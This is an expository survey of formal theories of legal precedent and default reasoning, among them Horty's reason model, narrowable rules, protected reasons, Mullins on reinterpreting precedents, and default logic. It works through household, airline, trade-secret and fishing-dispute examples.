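Suppose Jack refuses Max because of the homework. His decision ranks {nine or older}, {chores done} and the two together below {homework unfinished}. Jo's ranking of the dinner below the child's age remains, so Emma's case constrains Jack and Jo just as it did before. A precedent always keeps its force when a court distinguishes it, because the priority ordering combines the rankings from every case, and a new case can add rankings but not remove them. A court can remove a ranking only by removing a case, as it does when it overrules one.

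A court also adds to the ordering when it follows a precedent. Suppose that Jack had never refused Max, and that on a third evening Jo lets Max stay up because he is at least nine. Max has finished his dinner this time but not his homework. The household has now ranked a child's age above unfinished dinner in one case and above unfinished homework in another. Then Sam comes to stay, and has finished neither dinner nor homework.

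Here Horty and Bench-Capon disagree with Lamond. In his account, as they describe it, a precedent consists of the stated reason plus a list of facts that courts have judged too weak to defeat it, and the list grows each time a court follows the precedent. Both the dinner and the homework would now be on the list, which would not record that no one has yet weighed them together. In the reason model, the rankings concern sets of factors, so the question about Sam is open. Jack may refuse him if he cites both failings. Citing only one would contradict Jo, who has held that neither is enough alone.

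Horty and Bench-Capon also leave out part of Lamond's theory, his suggestion that a precedent creates a reason that excludes certain other reasons from consideration and does not merely outweigh them. They say the idea may have merit but that they didn't need it for their account.

The model is also undemanding in a way that the word "ordering" may hide. Consider four evenings, on each of which a different child has one factor on each side:

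- Jo lets a child stay up because she is nine, despite the dinner.
- Jack refuses a child because of the homework, although he is nine.
- Jo lets a seven-year-old stay up because she did her chores, despite the homework.
- Jack refuses a seven-year-old because of the dinner, although he did his chores.

The rankings now run in a circle. The dinner ranks below age, age below homework, homework below chores and chores below the dinner. The case base still counts as consistent, because it would be inconsistent only if it ranked the same pair of reasons both ways, and each pair has come up only once. If the parents could chain their rankings together, the first three evenings would already put the dinner below the chores, and Jack's last decision would contradict them. Horty and Bench-Capon mention earlier work that permits chaining, including one version that allows it only among factors that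 serve the same value. Without chaining, later decision makers have more freedom, but "consistent" means less than most people would expect.

How much a decision adds to the ordering depends on how the court words its reason. In an example from Mullins, an airline refuses to let a passenger bring his pet crocodile on board. The crocodile is on a leash or in a cage, but it poses a safety or hygiene risk, and a court rules for the airline because of that risk. The next passenger wants to bring a dog that is also restrained and also poses a risk, but it is her assistance animal. On the reason model, the second court may rule that the airline discriminated against her because the dog is an assistance animal. It cannot rule for her because the dog is on a leash, since the first court considered that fact and ranked it below the risk. The result model also allows the court to rule for her, but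 does not restrict which reason it gives.

Suppose the second court rules for the passenger and cites only that the dog assists her. A third passenger then arrives with an assistance dog that poses the same risk but isn't restrained. Under the forcing test, she must win, because the stated reason applies and the airline has nothing new to cite. If the second court had also cited the restraint, the third court would have been free to rule for the airline. Mullins notes that a reason made up of more factors binds later courts less, because a new case is less likely to contain all of them. On the result model, the third court would be free to rule either way, whatever reason the second court gave. Theorists disagree about whether a court's choice of words should matter this much.

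## Does a precedent bind through a rule, a reason or only its facts?

Whether the third airline passenger wins depends on what the decision about the second one established. She wins if that court made a rule that assistance animals may board, or if it ranked the need for assistance above the risk. If only the facts and outcome of the earlier case matter, a court can rule against her because her dog isn't restrained. Legal theorists have defended all three views, though the view that precedents rank reasons is very close to one version of the view that they create rules.

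### Rules that later courts may narrow

On the standard model, a precedent creates a rule and later courts may modify it. Raz, building on Simpson's work, set two conditions on how they may do so:

1. A later court may only add restrictions, so the new version of the rule never applies where the old one didn't.
2. The new version must still give the original outcome in the case that introduced the rule, and in every later case that relied on it.

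Jack changes Jo's rule to "Children of nine and over can stay up unless they haven't done their homework", which meets both conditions. Horty gives two other changes that would also have kept Max from staying up but fail. "Girls can stay up" breaks the first condition, because it would let a seven-year-old girl stay up, which Jo's rule did not. "Children of nine and over who have finished their dinner can stay up" is narrower than Jo's rule but breaks the second condition, because Emma hadn't finished her dinner.

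Horty asked why a court that thinks it can improve a rule should accept these particular limits. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* he answers by proving that the standard model and the reason model allow exactly the same decisions. In his version of the standard model, a court narrows an old rule by citing a reason for the opposite outcome, and that reason becomes an exception to the rule.

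- If Y doesn't contain all of R, the old rule doesn't apply and the court can leave it alone.
- If Y does contain all of R, the court has to change "if R, then s" to "if R, then s, unless S". Adding an exception always meets the first condition. It meets the second condition unless X contains S, in which case the exception would have applied in the old case too and the rule would no longer give the old outcome.

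So the standard model forbids the decision exactly when Y contains R and X contains S, and so does the conflict test on the reason model. If there are many precedents, the court checks each opposing one this way, starting from the rules as the earlier courts first stated them. Horty can therefore explain why the two conditions are the right ones, because a court that meets them keeps the shared ranking of reasons consistent.

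The proof that the two models agree holds only if courts narrow rules by citing reasons for the other side, and not by adding requirements drawn from facts that helped the earlier winner. Taken literally, Raz's conditions would also let Jack narrow the rule to "children of nine and over who have done their chores", since that is narrower and Emma had done hers. Jack could then refuse Sam, the cousin who neglected his chores and left his dinner, although the reason model requires Jack to let him stay up. Real courts sometimes add requirements of this kind, and Mullins's 2026 article is about that practice.

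Horty still prefers the reason model, and gives three grounds in *Supporting the Reason Model* (2025), a chapter of his book on the logic of precedent. First, the model describes how a person could actually reason under precedent, by weighing the reasons in a new case as usual except where past cases have already ranked them. Second, it clearly separates distinguishing a precedent from overruling it. Third, it explains more deeply how precedents constrain later courts, which on this view inherit earlier judgments about which reasons matter more.

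The two models always allow the same decisions, so these grounds can only concern which model explains precedent better. The second ground is also weaker than it looks, because a defender of the standard model can likewise count a change as distinguishing if it meets Raz's conditions and as overruling if it doesn't. Horty's advantage is that he can explain why those conditions separate the two.

Broughton objects that the standard model leaves a court as free to modify a superior court's precedents as its own. He argues that no model can capture the US doctrine of precedent unless it treats the two kinds of precedent differently, and he builds one that adjusts the constraint according to the relationship between the courts. The reason model allows the same decisions as the standard model, so it needs the same correction.

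### The argument for strict rules

Alexander and Sherwin think Raz's conditions don't limit judges, because a judge who wants a forbidden rule can always write an equivalent one that meets them. Suppose Jack wants only children who finish their dinner to stay up. He can announce that children of nine and over may stay up if they have finished their dinner, or if their name is Emma and the day is last Tuesday. This rule is narrower than Jo's and still lets Emma stay up, but from now on it has the same effect as the rule Jack wasn't allowed to make.

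In Horty's version, Jack can't use the date to avoid the precedent, because every exception has to be a listed factor that counts against staying up, and the date isn't one. But this works only if the list is fixed. If Jack can add a factor whenever he needs one, he can get around nearly any precedent.

The objection relies on a demanding idea of constraint, on which a precedent constrains a judge only when it makes her decide against her own view of the case. Rigoni (2014) accepts this idea for the sake of argument in *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*. In his example, Betty sues Abel, claiming that his adult bookstore is a nuisance. The judge agrees with Betty but has to find for Abel, because an earlier case held that such shops are not nuisances.

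In his dissertation, *Legal Rules, Legal Reasoning, and Nonmonotonic Logic* (2014), Rigoni compares a precedent, as Alexander and Sherwin understand it, to the limit set by having only $400 to spend on a suit. The buyer can weigh price against other considerations when choosing between a $200 suit and a $300 one, but can't buy a $500 suit however good it is.

They have an argument for making the limit that rigid. Suppose judges followed a rule only when they thought the value of keeping it outweighed the harm of applying it in the case at hand. If every judge knew that the others did this, nobody could rely on the rule, so keeping it would have little value and judges would have little reason to follow it. Judges can therefore get the benefits of rules only if they don't reconsider those benefits in each case.

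On the strict view, distinguishing a case is a way of refusing to follow its rule. Suppose an earlier court held that adult bookstores in areas zoned residential are nuisances. Abel's area is zoned residential, but 90 percent of its buildings are now commercial. One judge might make an exception for areas like Abel's, while another might declare that adult bookstores in residential areas are not nuisances. Both judges have replaced the old rule with one they like better. Alexander and Sherwin accept that their theory can't separate distinguishing from overruling. Rigoni thinks this is a serious problem, because US trial courts can distinguish precedents but can't overrule them. If the two were the same, a trial judge would be as free to depart from precedent as the highest appeal court.

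### Can analogy constrain anyone?

Alexander and Sherwin also attack the main alternative to rules, reasoning by analogy, in which a judge compares the new case with an old one and decides them alike if they are similar enough. They apply the label to almost any theory that tries to make sense of distinguishing, including those of Raz and Horty. Any two cases have countless similarities and differences, so the judge has to decide which similarities matter. They argue that she can do this only by intuition or by deduction from principles. If she relies on intuition, the precedent doesn't constrain her in any way that others could predict or check. If she deduces the similarity from a principle, for example that adult bookstores and adult video stores are both nuisances, the principle decides the case and the precedent adds nothing.

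Rigoni replies that some principles determine which cases a judge must treat alike but not how she must treat them. Suppose that danger to neighbouring children matters in nuisance cases, and that adult bookstores and adult video stores pose the same danger. A judge who accepts both claims must treat the two kinds of shop the same way, but she still needs a past case to find out whether they are nuisances. This answers the objection about deduction, because the precedent supplies something that the principles don't.

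Rigoni answers the objection about intuition by arguing that people can learn to see relevant similarities, much as a baseball player learns to judge where a ball will land. Such a skill needn't be arbitrary, and it can reflect the values of the people who taught it. He adds that Alexander and Sherwin rely on a similar skill themselves. If a court has held that bookstores are not nuisances, someone has to decide whether that includes adult bookstores, and Alexander and Sherwin write that interpreting rules is a matter of knowing how. If unexplained know-how is acceptable in interpreting a rule, it is hard to see why it should be unacceptable in analogy.

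Frederick Schauer, another defender of rules, argues that analogy can support a decision but never force an unwelcome one. A president who wants to invade Iraq will compare it to Germany in the 1930s, and one who doesn't will find that comparison unconvincing. Rigoni answers that nobody has shown this bias to be unavoidable, and that a judge who dislikes a rule may be just as biased in working out what the earlier court meant by it. He admits that there is much speculation and very little evidence about what goes on in judges' minds. His reply shows that rule theorists haven't established an advantage here, though judges who reason by analogy may still be biased.

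Another objection applies to distinguishing in general. If a judge can always find some difference between two cases, and any difference entitles her to depart from the precedent, the precedent never constrains her. Rigoni thinks that theories based on reasons, such as Horty's and Lamond's, answer this objection best. On the reason model, a difference allows her to depart only if it is a reason for the other side that the earlier court didn't have before it. In a nuisance case, for example, a difference in the plaintiff's sex wouldn't be grounds for departing. A judge who dislikes a precedent could still pretend that a fact is important, but rules are open to similar abuse, since a judge can pretend to misunderstand their words.

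Rigoni concludes only that analogical theories explain constraint at least as well as strict rules do, and explain distinguishing better. Alexander and Sherwin could accept this claim about how judges reason and still say that judges would do better with strict rules, because such rules settle more in advance. Under Jo's rule, Max stays up whether or not he did his homework, and people who mainly want predictable decisions may prefer that.

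Capps (2026), in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*, argues that precedents have more legal effect than the reason model allows. He points out that lawyers constantly draw analogies to precedents whose holdings don't cover the new case, which makes little sense if a precedent has no legal effect outside its holding. In his view, a judge must assume that the holding is true and revise her other beliefs as Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how to update degrees of belief, would require.

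Under the reason model, Emma's case has no bearing on Lucy, the seven-year-old in the household example who did her chores but didn't finish her dinner. On Capps's approach, Jack might infer from Jo's decision that an unfinished dinner isn't very serious, which would help Lucy. How much it helped her would depend on what else Jack believed, so the same precedents could bind two judges to different decisions. Anyone checking their decisions would need to know their other beliefs as well as the case base.

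### Reasons that exclude other reasons

Lamond rejected the view that precedents create rules before Horty built the reason model. In *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), he argued that distinguishing is hard to reconcile with the usual understanding of what rules are for. He held that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, and that later courts must treat the decision as correct. This gives them what he regarded as a protected reason, in Raz's sense.

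A protected reason is a reason to do something, combined with a reason not to act on certain considerations against it. A promise to be home by six is a reason to go home and a reason not to stay out merely because the company is good, though it may still allow for other considerations, such as an accident on the way. On this account, Jo's decision gives Jack a reason to let children of nine and over stay up, and a reason not to base a refusal on an unfinished dinner. Jack may still think the dinner matters a great deal, but he can't refuse because of it.

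Horty and Bench-Capon left exclusion out of their reason model. Mullins (2020) shows in *Protected Reasons and Precedential Constraint* that this does not weaken precedential constraint, because the reason model is, in an important sense, equivalent to a model with protected reasons.

The household example makes the result plausible. Whenever a child is nine or over, Emma's case excludes any reason for refusal that was already present on her evening. Jack therefore can't rely on the dinner, which was present then, but he can rely on the homework, which was not. The reason model permits the same refusals.

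Mullins also argues that protected reasons fit the experience of being bound by a precedent. A judge who follows a decision she thinks mistaken usually sets the losing side's reasons aside without coming to believe they are weak. This supports protected reasons as a description of the judge's thinking, but nobody could tell from her decisions whether she had set the reasons aside or ranked them lower.

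### Rereading a precedent

So narrowable rules, rankings and protected reasons all give Jack the same options. The facts-only view gives him more, and one common practice of appeal courts seems to support this view. In the 2026 article, Mullins calls the practice restrictive reinterpretation, in which a court replaces the clearly stated reason of a precedent with a longer one that includes more of the facts that favoured the winner.

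In the airline example, the third court would say that the earlier passenger won because her dog was an assistance animal and was also on a leash, so the precedent doesn't apply to the new dog, which isn't on a leash. The court relies on the absence of a fact that helped the earlier passenger, whereas ordinary distinguishing relies on a new fact that helps the airline.

Under the English rule of common employment, since abolished, an employer was not liable when one employee injured another. The House of Lords avoided applying the rule by reading the earlier cases as limited to employees engaged in the same enterprise or activity. Karl Llewellyn, an American legal realist who doubted that legal rules explain what judges do, noted that a later court can go as far as confining a case "to its particular facts". The legal scholar Arthur Goodhart held that a precedent's authority comes from its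 material facts and outcome, a view close to the result model.

A court might avoid the issue by adding a new factor for the airline, "the animal is not restrained", and distinguishing the earlier case in the normal way. Mullins finds this attractive for dogs but not as a general solution, because the absence of a helpful fact may be neutral and a court may not know whether the fact was absent. He therefore models the practice as it stands. A rereading turns (X, R, s) into (X, R′, s), where R′ contains all of R and every fact in R′ favoured the winner in X. The court can't change the outcome or invent facts. It couldn't reread the crocodile case as resting partly on the owner's failure to warn the airline, because he had warned it.

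Mullins then adds another precedent, in which a passenger had bought a separate ticket for her assistance dog. The case to be decided involves neither a leash nor a separate ticket.

| Case | For the passenger | For the airline | Reason the court gave | Reason after rereading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leash case | assistance dog; restrained | risk | assistance dog | assistance dog and restrained |
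| Ticket case | assistance dog; separate ticket | risk | assistance dog | assistance dog and separate ticket |
| New case | assistance dog | risk | to be decided | |

Either precedent, as originally decided, requires the court to rule for the new passenger. After both are reread, neither applies to her, and the court can rule for the airline. Under the result model, it could also have ruled for the airline.

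If courts may reread cases this way without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model. Mullins proves this in two steps. First, a rereading can remove rankings but never add any. If the reread case ranks U below V, then V contains R′, so V also contains R, and the original case already ranked U below V. A consistent case base therefore stays consistent however many of its cases a court rereads.

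For the second step, suppose courts have extended every stated reason to include all the facts that favoured the winner. The case base is still consistent, so Horty's result for courts that cite every factor on the winning side applies, and the two models force the same outcomes. In Prakken's trade secrets example, the precedents would then settle eight fact situations instead of 14.

Even after the collapse, rereading an old case cannot free a court from an outcome that the result model forces, because the old case's facts and outcome stay fixed. But courts' explanations of their decisions would have no binding force beyond that, and most legal theorists think they should.

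### Is rereading a kind of overruling?

Horty calls rereading a precedent "negative distinguishing" and regards it as overruling by implication, not as a way of distinguishing the case. Distinguishing a case leaves every old ranking in place, but when the third court rereads the leash case, it deletes the ranking of the risk below the need for assistance. A court without the power to overrule should not do that.

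Mullins agrees that rereading the leash case is a form of overruling, but a constrained one. Overruling the case outright would remove its ranking of reasons, whereas after a rereading the need for assistance and the leash together still outrank the risk.

He traces the difference between rereading and distinguishing to the limits of a court's authority. A court can settle only the dispute in front of it, so a later court that relies on a new fact takes nothing away from the earlier one, but a later court that rewrites the earlier reason does and needs a special power to do so. The American scholar Richard Re similarly accepts narrow readings of ambiguous precedents but treats a narrow reading of a clear one as partial overruling. The English writers Rupert Cross and J. W. Harris are more tolerant of narrowing, since later courts need some way to check a court's power to phrase its reasons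 as broadly as it likes.

Horty's answer protects the reason model by definition, and Mullins doesn't think that is enough, because appeal courts do reread precedents. He first limits rereading to courts that can overrule, so that lower courts remain bound by stated reasons and the collapse affects only the top of the hierarchy. He also argues that, on the result model, the third court would have no reason to reread the leash case, because the case doesn't constrain it. On the reason model, the court has to offer a rereading because the stated reason applies.

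His most interesting argument is that a reason becomes harder to rewrite each time a court applies it to different facts. Suppose two cases are related if they have the same stated reason and share at least one factor for the losing side, and suppose a court that rereads one case must reread all its related cases in the same way. A longer reason can then use only facts that all the related cases have in common. The leash case and the ticket case are related. The court can't add the leash to both, because the dog in the ticket case wasn't on one, and it can't add the ticket to both either. The two cases share only the assistance dog, so the original reason stands.

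Mullins offers this test of relatedness only as an illustration, and it would be easy to get around because it requires identical reasons. If the second court had written "assistance dog with a ticket", the cases would not be related and neither would protect the other. He also declines to make the requirement strict, because a strict one would let reasons bind beyond the facts of the cases in which courts applied them. He says instead that a court may formally reread one case alone, but that doing so will look opportunistic and be hard to justify. So for a court with the power to reread, only the facts and outcomes bind formally, and the stated reasons are protected because other lawyers expect the court to be coherent.

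### What to write down

The dispute has practical consequences for anyone who keeps a file of decisions, such as a hospital ethics committee. The committee can start its file before choosing between narrowable rules, rankings and protected reasons, because all three use the same record of facts, reason and outcome. But it has to record the reason for each decision at the time, because it can't recover the reason later from the facts and outcome. If three facts favoured the winner, as in *Mason*, the decision could have rested on any of seven combinations of them.

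The committee should also record facts that favoured the winner but played no part in the stated reason. Under the reason model, it could leave these facts out without changing what its decisions require. But the result model uses them, and they are also needed to check later rereadings of a case. For example, a member who claims that an old decision depended on the patient's age can be right only if age was a factor in that case.

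The committee then has to decide who may reinterpret its stated reasons. If every later member can, the reasons add no formal constraint beyond that of the facts and outcomes. If only some can, those members should record the new reason beside the old one and mark the change as a partial overruling, so that others can see which rankings no longer hold. Mullins suggests extending the record of a case to include the earlier cases that the court followed or distinguished. A member considering reinterpreting a decision could then look up every later decision that relied on it.

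## How do reasons work as defaults, and how can precedent rank them?

Emma's case doesn't dictate Jack's decision on most evenings, so he still has to get from the reasons to a yes or a no. The reason model lets him check whether a decision fits the earlier ones, but it doesn't describe how he reaches it. Horty (2012) developed a general theory of how to get from reasons to a decision in *Reasons as Defaults*, and he has since combined it with his account of precedent.

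The theory rests on default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980. A default is a rule that supports its conclusion when its premise holds, unless something defeats or excludes it. New facts can therefore undo a conclusion drawn by default, which never happens in ordinary logic. A standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally aren't. Someone who knows only that Nixon was a Quaker may conclude that he was a pacifist, but she may have to give up that conclusion once she learns that he was a Republican. If the default about Quakers has priority, she can keep it. If neither default has priority, there are two coherent sets of conclusions, and the logic doesn't determine which to accept.

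### A promise and a rescue

A default theory consists of some facts, some defaults, and a priority ordering of the defaults, which may leave some of them unranked. Suppose Jo has promised Emma to be at the school play at six. On the way she sees a child drowning in a river, and she can't save the child and be on time. The facts are that she promised, that a child is drowning, and that she can't do both things. There are two defaults:

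- If Jo promised to be at the play at six, she goes to the play.
- If a child is drowning, she rescues the child.

The rescue default has the higher priority. To find out what Jo should do, we consider each set of defaults she might act on. Such a set is called a scenario. Relative to a scenario, a default is

- triggered, if the facts and the conclusions of the chosen defaults together imply its premise;
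- conflicted, if they imply the opposite of its conclusion;
- defeated, if there is a triggered default of higher priority whose conclusion, given the facts, rules out its own;
- binding, if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it. Jo has four scenarios to check.

| Scenario | Which defaults are binding relative to it? | Stable? |
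|---|---|---|
| Neither default | The rescue default | No, because it leaves out a binding default |
| Promise only | None; the promise default is defeated and the rescue default is conflicted | No |
| Rescue only | The rescue default | Yes |
| Both defaults | None; the two conclusions contradict the facts, so both defaults are conflicted | No |

Jo should therefore rescue the child. If there were no child in the river, the promise default would be binding and she should go to the play. Adding the fact that a child is in the river removes that conclusion.

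Stability isn't enough to make a scenario acceptable, because a default could support itself. For example, the scenario that contains only the default "if Max is lying, conclude that Max is lying" is stable even with no evidence against Max, since the default's conclusion is also its premise. Horty therefore also requires that we can build the scenario in stages, starting with defaults that the facts alone trigger, then adding those that the first conclusions trigger, and so on. He calls a stable scenario that passes this test proper. An extension is everything that follows from the facts together with the conclusions of a proper scenario.

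On this theory, a reason is the premise of a triggered default. Jo's promise is still a reason to go to the play while she is pulling the child out of the water, because its default is still triggered, but the reason to rescue the child defeats it. This fits the common thought that she owes Emma an explanation afterwards, which she wouldn't if the emergency had cancelled the promise.

Priorities may also fail to settle a conflict. Suppose there is no emergency, but Jo has carelessly promised Max to be at his football match at the same time, and neither promise outranks the other. Then there are two proper scenarios. Horty develops two accounts of how reasons determine what a person ought to do, and they give different answers here. On the first, Jo ought to do whatever at least one proper scenario supports, so she ought to go to the play and she ought to go to the match, although she can't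 do both. On the second, she ought to do only what every proper scenario supports, which is to go to one or the other. Many philosophers think the first answer is incoherent, and Horty spends a chapter on their objections. A court has to decide for one side even when the priorities don't settle the case, so the natural counterpart for precedent is that a court may reach any outcome that at least one proper scenario supports.

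### Reasoning about priorities

Jo's example assumed that rescue outranks promise. People usually have reasons for their rankings too, and they sometimes disagree about them. Horty's first extension of the theory lets defaults support conclusions about which defaults outrank others. Each default gets a name so that other defaults can refer to it. Jo might accept the default "if one duty concerns a life and another concerns a promised pleasure, the first outranks the second". She might also have learned from an uncle the default "if one duty is to family and another is to a stranger, the first outranks the second". The drowning child is a stranger, so these two defaults conflict, and Jo needs a further default to rank one above the other.

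This looks circular because we judge a scenario by an ordering that the scenario itself supplies. Horty's solution is to derive priorities from a candidate scenario's own conclusions, then test the scenario under those priorities in the usual way. If Jo thinks that saving lives matters more than family loyalty, only the scenario in which she rescues the child passes. If she has no view about that, two scenarios pass, one for each ranking. We can use the logic to work out what follows from her values, but not to find better ones.

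### Taking a reason out of play

A consideration can also remove a reason without outweighing it. In an example from Joseph Raz, Colin has promised his wife to make decisions about their son's education only on the basis of what is good for the boy. If they send him to an expensive school, Colin can't leave his job to write a book. That is a reason against the school, but his promise bars him from acting on it, however strong it is. The promise gives Colin what Raz calls an exclusionary reason, which is the part of a protected reason that rules out other considerations.

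Horty represents exclusion with defaults whose conclusion is that another default is out. A default that is out can't be triggered, so its premise provides no reason. A defeated default still provides a reason, as Jo's promise did. For Raz, Colin's wish to write the book remains a reason, though one he should refrain from acting on, whereas under Horty's definition it is not a reason in this decision.

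Horty's theory makes exclusion independent of rank. An earlier version treated exclusion as an extreme loss of priority, with a threshold below which defaults stopped counting. Excluding one default therefore excluded every default ranked below it. Suppose a colonel orders a soldier to ignore a major because the major is drunk, and the soldier then gets an order from a sober captain. The captain ranks below the major, so the threshold would exclude his order too, but the soldier has no reason to ignore him.

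### Facts that change sides

Moral particularists deny that morality depends on general principles. Their best-known defender, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, argues from holism about reasons, the view that whether a fact is a reason, and for what, depends on the other facts in the case. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to the friend, but not if the friend stole it from a library. The same fact can even support conflicting conclusions in different cases. If an object looks red to someone, that is normally a reason for her to believe it is red, but if she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason for her to believe the object is blue. Dancy argues that if reasons vary like this, we have no grounds to expect general principles to capture them.

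Horty replies by modelling the drug case with three defaults:

- If the object looks red, it is red.
- If the object looks red and she has taken the drug, it is blue.
- If she has taken the drug, the first default is out.

Without the drug, only the first default is triggered, and the red appearance is a reason to believe that the object is red. With the drug, the first default is excluded and the second supports the opposite belief. The appearance is no longer a reason to believe that the object is red, as Dancy says it shouldn't be, but the list of defaults hasn't changed. If defaults count as principles, holism is compatible with principles, and the argument that holism rules them out fails.

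The reply works against that inference, but a particularist still has several responses. In Horty's model, the reason to believe that the object is blue is the appearance together with the drug. Dancy would say that the appearance alone is the reason, and that the drug is a background condition that lets it be one. This may be only a difference in description, since both lead to the same belief. A harder question is whether anyone could write down all the conditions under which a moral default is excluded. Horty shows that a fixed set of defaults could produce holistic behaviour. Dancy can accept this and still think it would be an extraordinary coincidence if morality consisted of such a set.

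Particularists also need something like defaults. If any fact can be a reason in the right setting, pain would seem no more morally important than the colour of someone's shoelaces. Some particularists therefore call certain facts default reasons, which count unless something switches them off, while other facts count only when something switches them on. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that nearly every way of drawing this distinction is either implausible or too weak to solve the problem, and that particularists should instead restrict what can be a reason.

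A list of factors is one way of being less generous, but it goes further than Dancy could accept, because a factor by definition always favours the same side. One situation in trade secrets law is hard to reconcile with this definition. The defendant normally benefits if the plaintiff told outsiders her secret, but the disclosure doesn't seem to help him if all the outsiders had signed agreements to keep it. CATO handles this by listing "outsiders bound to secrecy" as a separate factor for the plaintiff that competes with the disclosure.

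In the reason model, this coding can give the wrong result. Suppose a plaintiff won because of her security measures, although others could reverse-engineer her product. A later plaintiff took the same measures and her product has the same weakness, but she also disclosed her secret to some outsiders, all bound to secrecy. The disclosure is a new factor for the defendant, so the precedent doesn't force a decision for the plaintiff, and the court may rule against her by citing a disclosure that did her no harm. The outsiders' secrecy agreements don't change this, because the test for whether a precedent forces a decision ignores extra factors on the winning side. If a default excludes the disclosure when the outsiders are bound to secrecy, the defendant has nothing new to cite and the plaintiff must win.

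A more detailed list of factors would work as well. The analyst could replace the disclosure factor with "disclosed to outsiders who were free to repeat it", which always favours the defendant. Facts that change sides need the same treatment. People's enjoyment of an event usually counts in favour of holding it, but seems to count against it if the event is a public execution. The analyst could use separate factors for innocent enjoyment and enjoyment of cruelty. Factors with fixed sides can therefore accommodate Dancy's examples, but only if whoever writes the list has noticed every setting in which a fact changes its role, and if Dancy is right, there is no end to those settings.

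How much this matters probably depends on the subject. IBP's success with CATO's fixed factors suggests that exceptions are manageable in a narrow field of law, but it is weak evidence about everyday morality, where judges haven't spent a century sorting the relevant facts.

### Do reasons add up?

Default logic compares reasons one at a time. Suppose Jack has promised to help a neighbour move house on Saturday. Max's match and Emma's recital are both reasons to cancel, but each is weaker than the promise. Perhaps the two together should outweigh it. With only these three defaults they never will, because the promise defeats each of the others separately and the theory has no operation for adding them up.

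The usual reply is to add another default whose premise is that both events fall on Saturday, and to rank it above the promise. The extra default is useful because a rule that added reasons up automatically would go wrong in cases like Prakken's jogging example, where heat and rain together affect the decision differently from either alone. Someone has to judge how much weight each combination has, and the extra default records that judgment.

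Ranking combinations of reasons takes many judgments, because each combination needs its own place in the ordering and default logic allows a combination to rank below one of its parts. Factor models avoid most of this work by assuming that an additional factor never weakens the side it favors. A user of plain default logic would have to rank the combinations separately or adopt a similar assumption.

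### The corporal's orders

Another objection concerns chains of defaults. Corporal O'Reilly takes orders from a captain, a major and a colonel, listed here from lowest to highest rank. The captain orders him to turn on the heating in winter. The major orders him to keep the window shut in winter. The colonel orders him to open the window whenever the heating is on. It is winter. What should O'Reilly do?

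In Horty's theory there is one proper scenario, in which O'Reilly turns on the heating and opens the window. Winter triggers the captain's order, and neither of the other orders contradicts it. Once the heating is on, the colonel's order is triggered, and it defeats the major's. O'Reilly therefore obeys the captain and disobeys the major, although if he had left the heating off, he would have disobeyed only the captain, the lowest-ranking of the three.

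Horty defends this answer by saying that O'Reilly's job is to carry out each order as issued unless it conflicts with one from a higher rank. No one has ordered him to leave the heating off, so he follows the captain's order. He then follows the colonel's order about the window over the major's.

That account is reasonable for a corporal's duties, but it works poorly for people who plan ahead. The logician Jörg Hansen has a similar puzzle about a party. A guest's mother has told him not to drive if he drinks, his best friend wants him to do the driving, and an acquaintance wants him to have a drink with her. If his mother's instruction ranks highest and the acquaintance's request lowest, the theory gives the same result as for O'Reilly, so the guest has the drink and can't drive. Most people would say he should refuse the drink, because he can see that accepting it will keep him from driving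 for his friend, which is more important. Getting that answer would require comparing whole courses of action as well as individual defaults.

The puzzle can arise only when the conclusion of one default triggers another. In the models of precedent described so far, each factor supports an outcome directly, so the puzzle doesn't affect them. It would become relevant if a program reasoned in several steps.

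### Deciding for oneself within limits

In *The Logic of Precedent*, Horty (2025) combines the two theories. He starts with natural reasoning, which is how a court would weigh the reasons if it had no precedents, and then changes the process so that the court respects the priorities set by past cases. The resulting process, constrained natural reasoning, needs only the tools already introduced.

Researchers in AI and law have used old disputes about wild animals as examples since 1993. In *Young v Hitchens*, decided in England in 1844, Young, a commercial fisherman, had almost closed his net around a shoal of pilchards when Hitchens rowed in and took the fish. The court found for Hitchens because Young had never had possession of them. If another fisherman lost his catch in the same way to someone who wasn't competing with him or earning a living, two factors would remain: the plaintiff was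 pursuing his livelihood, and he never had possession of the fish.

The later court has two defaults about the outcome:

- d1: if the plaintiff never had possession, the defendant wins.
- d2: if the plaintiff was pursuing his livelihood, the plaintiff wins.

Suppose the court thinks that the law should above all protect productive work, while a strict requirement of possession mainly makes the law more certain. That gives it a default about priorities:

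- d3: because d2 promotes economic value and d1 promotes certainty, d1 ranks below d2.

If there were no precedents, the only proper scenario would be {d2, d3}, and the plaintiff would win. *Young* adds a default that points the other way, because the court in that case ranked the fisherman's livelihood below his lack of possession:

- d4: because of *Young*, d2 ranks below d1.

Now d3 and d4 conflict. To treat *Young* as binding, the court also needs a general default that priorities derived from binding cases prevail over its own. Here it says:

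- d5: because d4 comes from a binding case and d3 from the court's own values, d3 ranks below d4.

The only proper scenario is now {d1, d4, d5}. The precedent's ranking replaces the court's own, so the reason based on lack of possession defeats the reason based on livelihood, and the defendant wins. The court still weighs reasons by its ordinary method. Where no past case has ranked the reasons, there is no default like d4, and the court relies on its own values.

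Horty proves that decisions reached under hard, or absolute, constraints of this kind satisfy the reason model. To see why, suppose a court with a consistent case base decides a dispute with facts Y for not s, on the basis of reason S. By the conflict test, this decision could conflict with a precedent (X, R, s) only if Y contains R and X contains S. But then R's default would be triggered, and the precedent would rank it above S's default, so S would be defeated and the court couldn't have relied on it.

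In this form, each precedent contributes something very like a rule. The stated reason in *Young* becomes the default "if the plaintiff never had possession, the defendant wins", which has a position in the ordering. Horty takes this as support for the view that precedents create defeasible rules, which hold unless something stronger applies. He thinks legal theorists have neglected this view because nobody had a clear logic for such rules until default logic was developed.

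Under this construction, a group of judges gradually builds an ordering that mixes their values and depends partly on which judge happens to hear which case. If one judge cares most about certainty and another cares most about productive work, whichever hears the first fishing dispute decides how both must rank livelihood against possession, until a court with the power to overrule that decision does so. The other judge may settle the next undecided pair of reasons. Horty presents this as one sensible way to combine the values of many people, but doesn't claim that it gives the best ordering.

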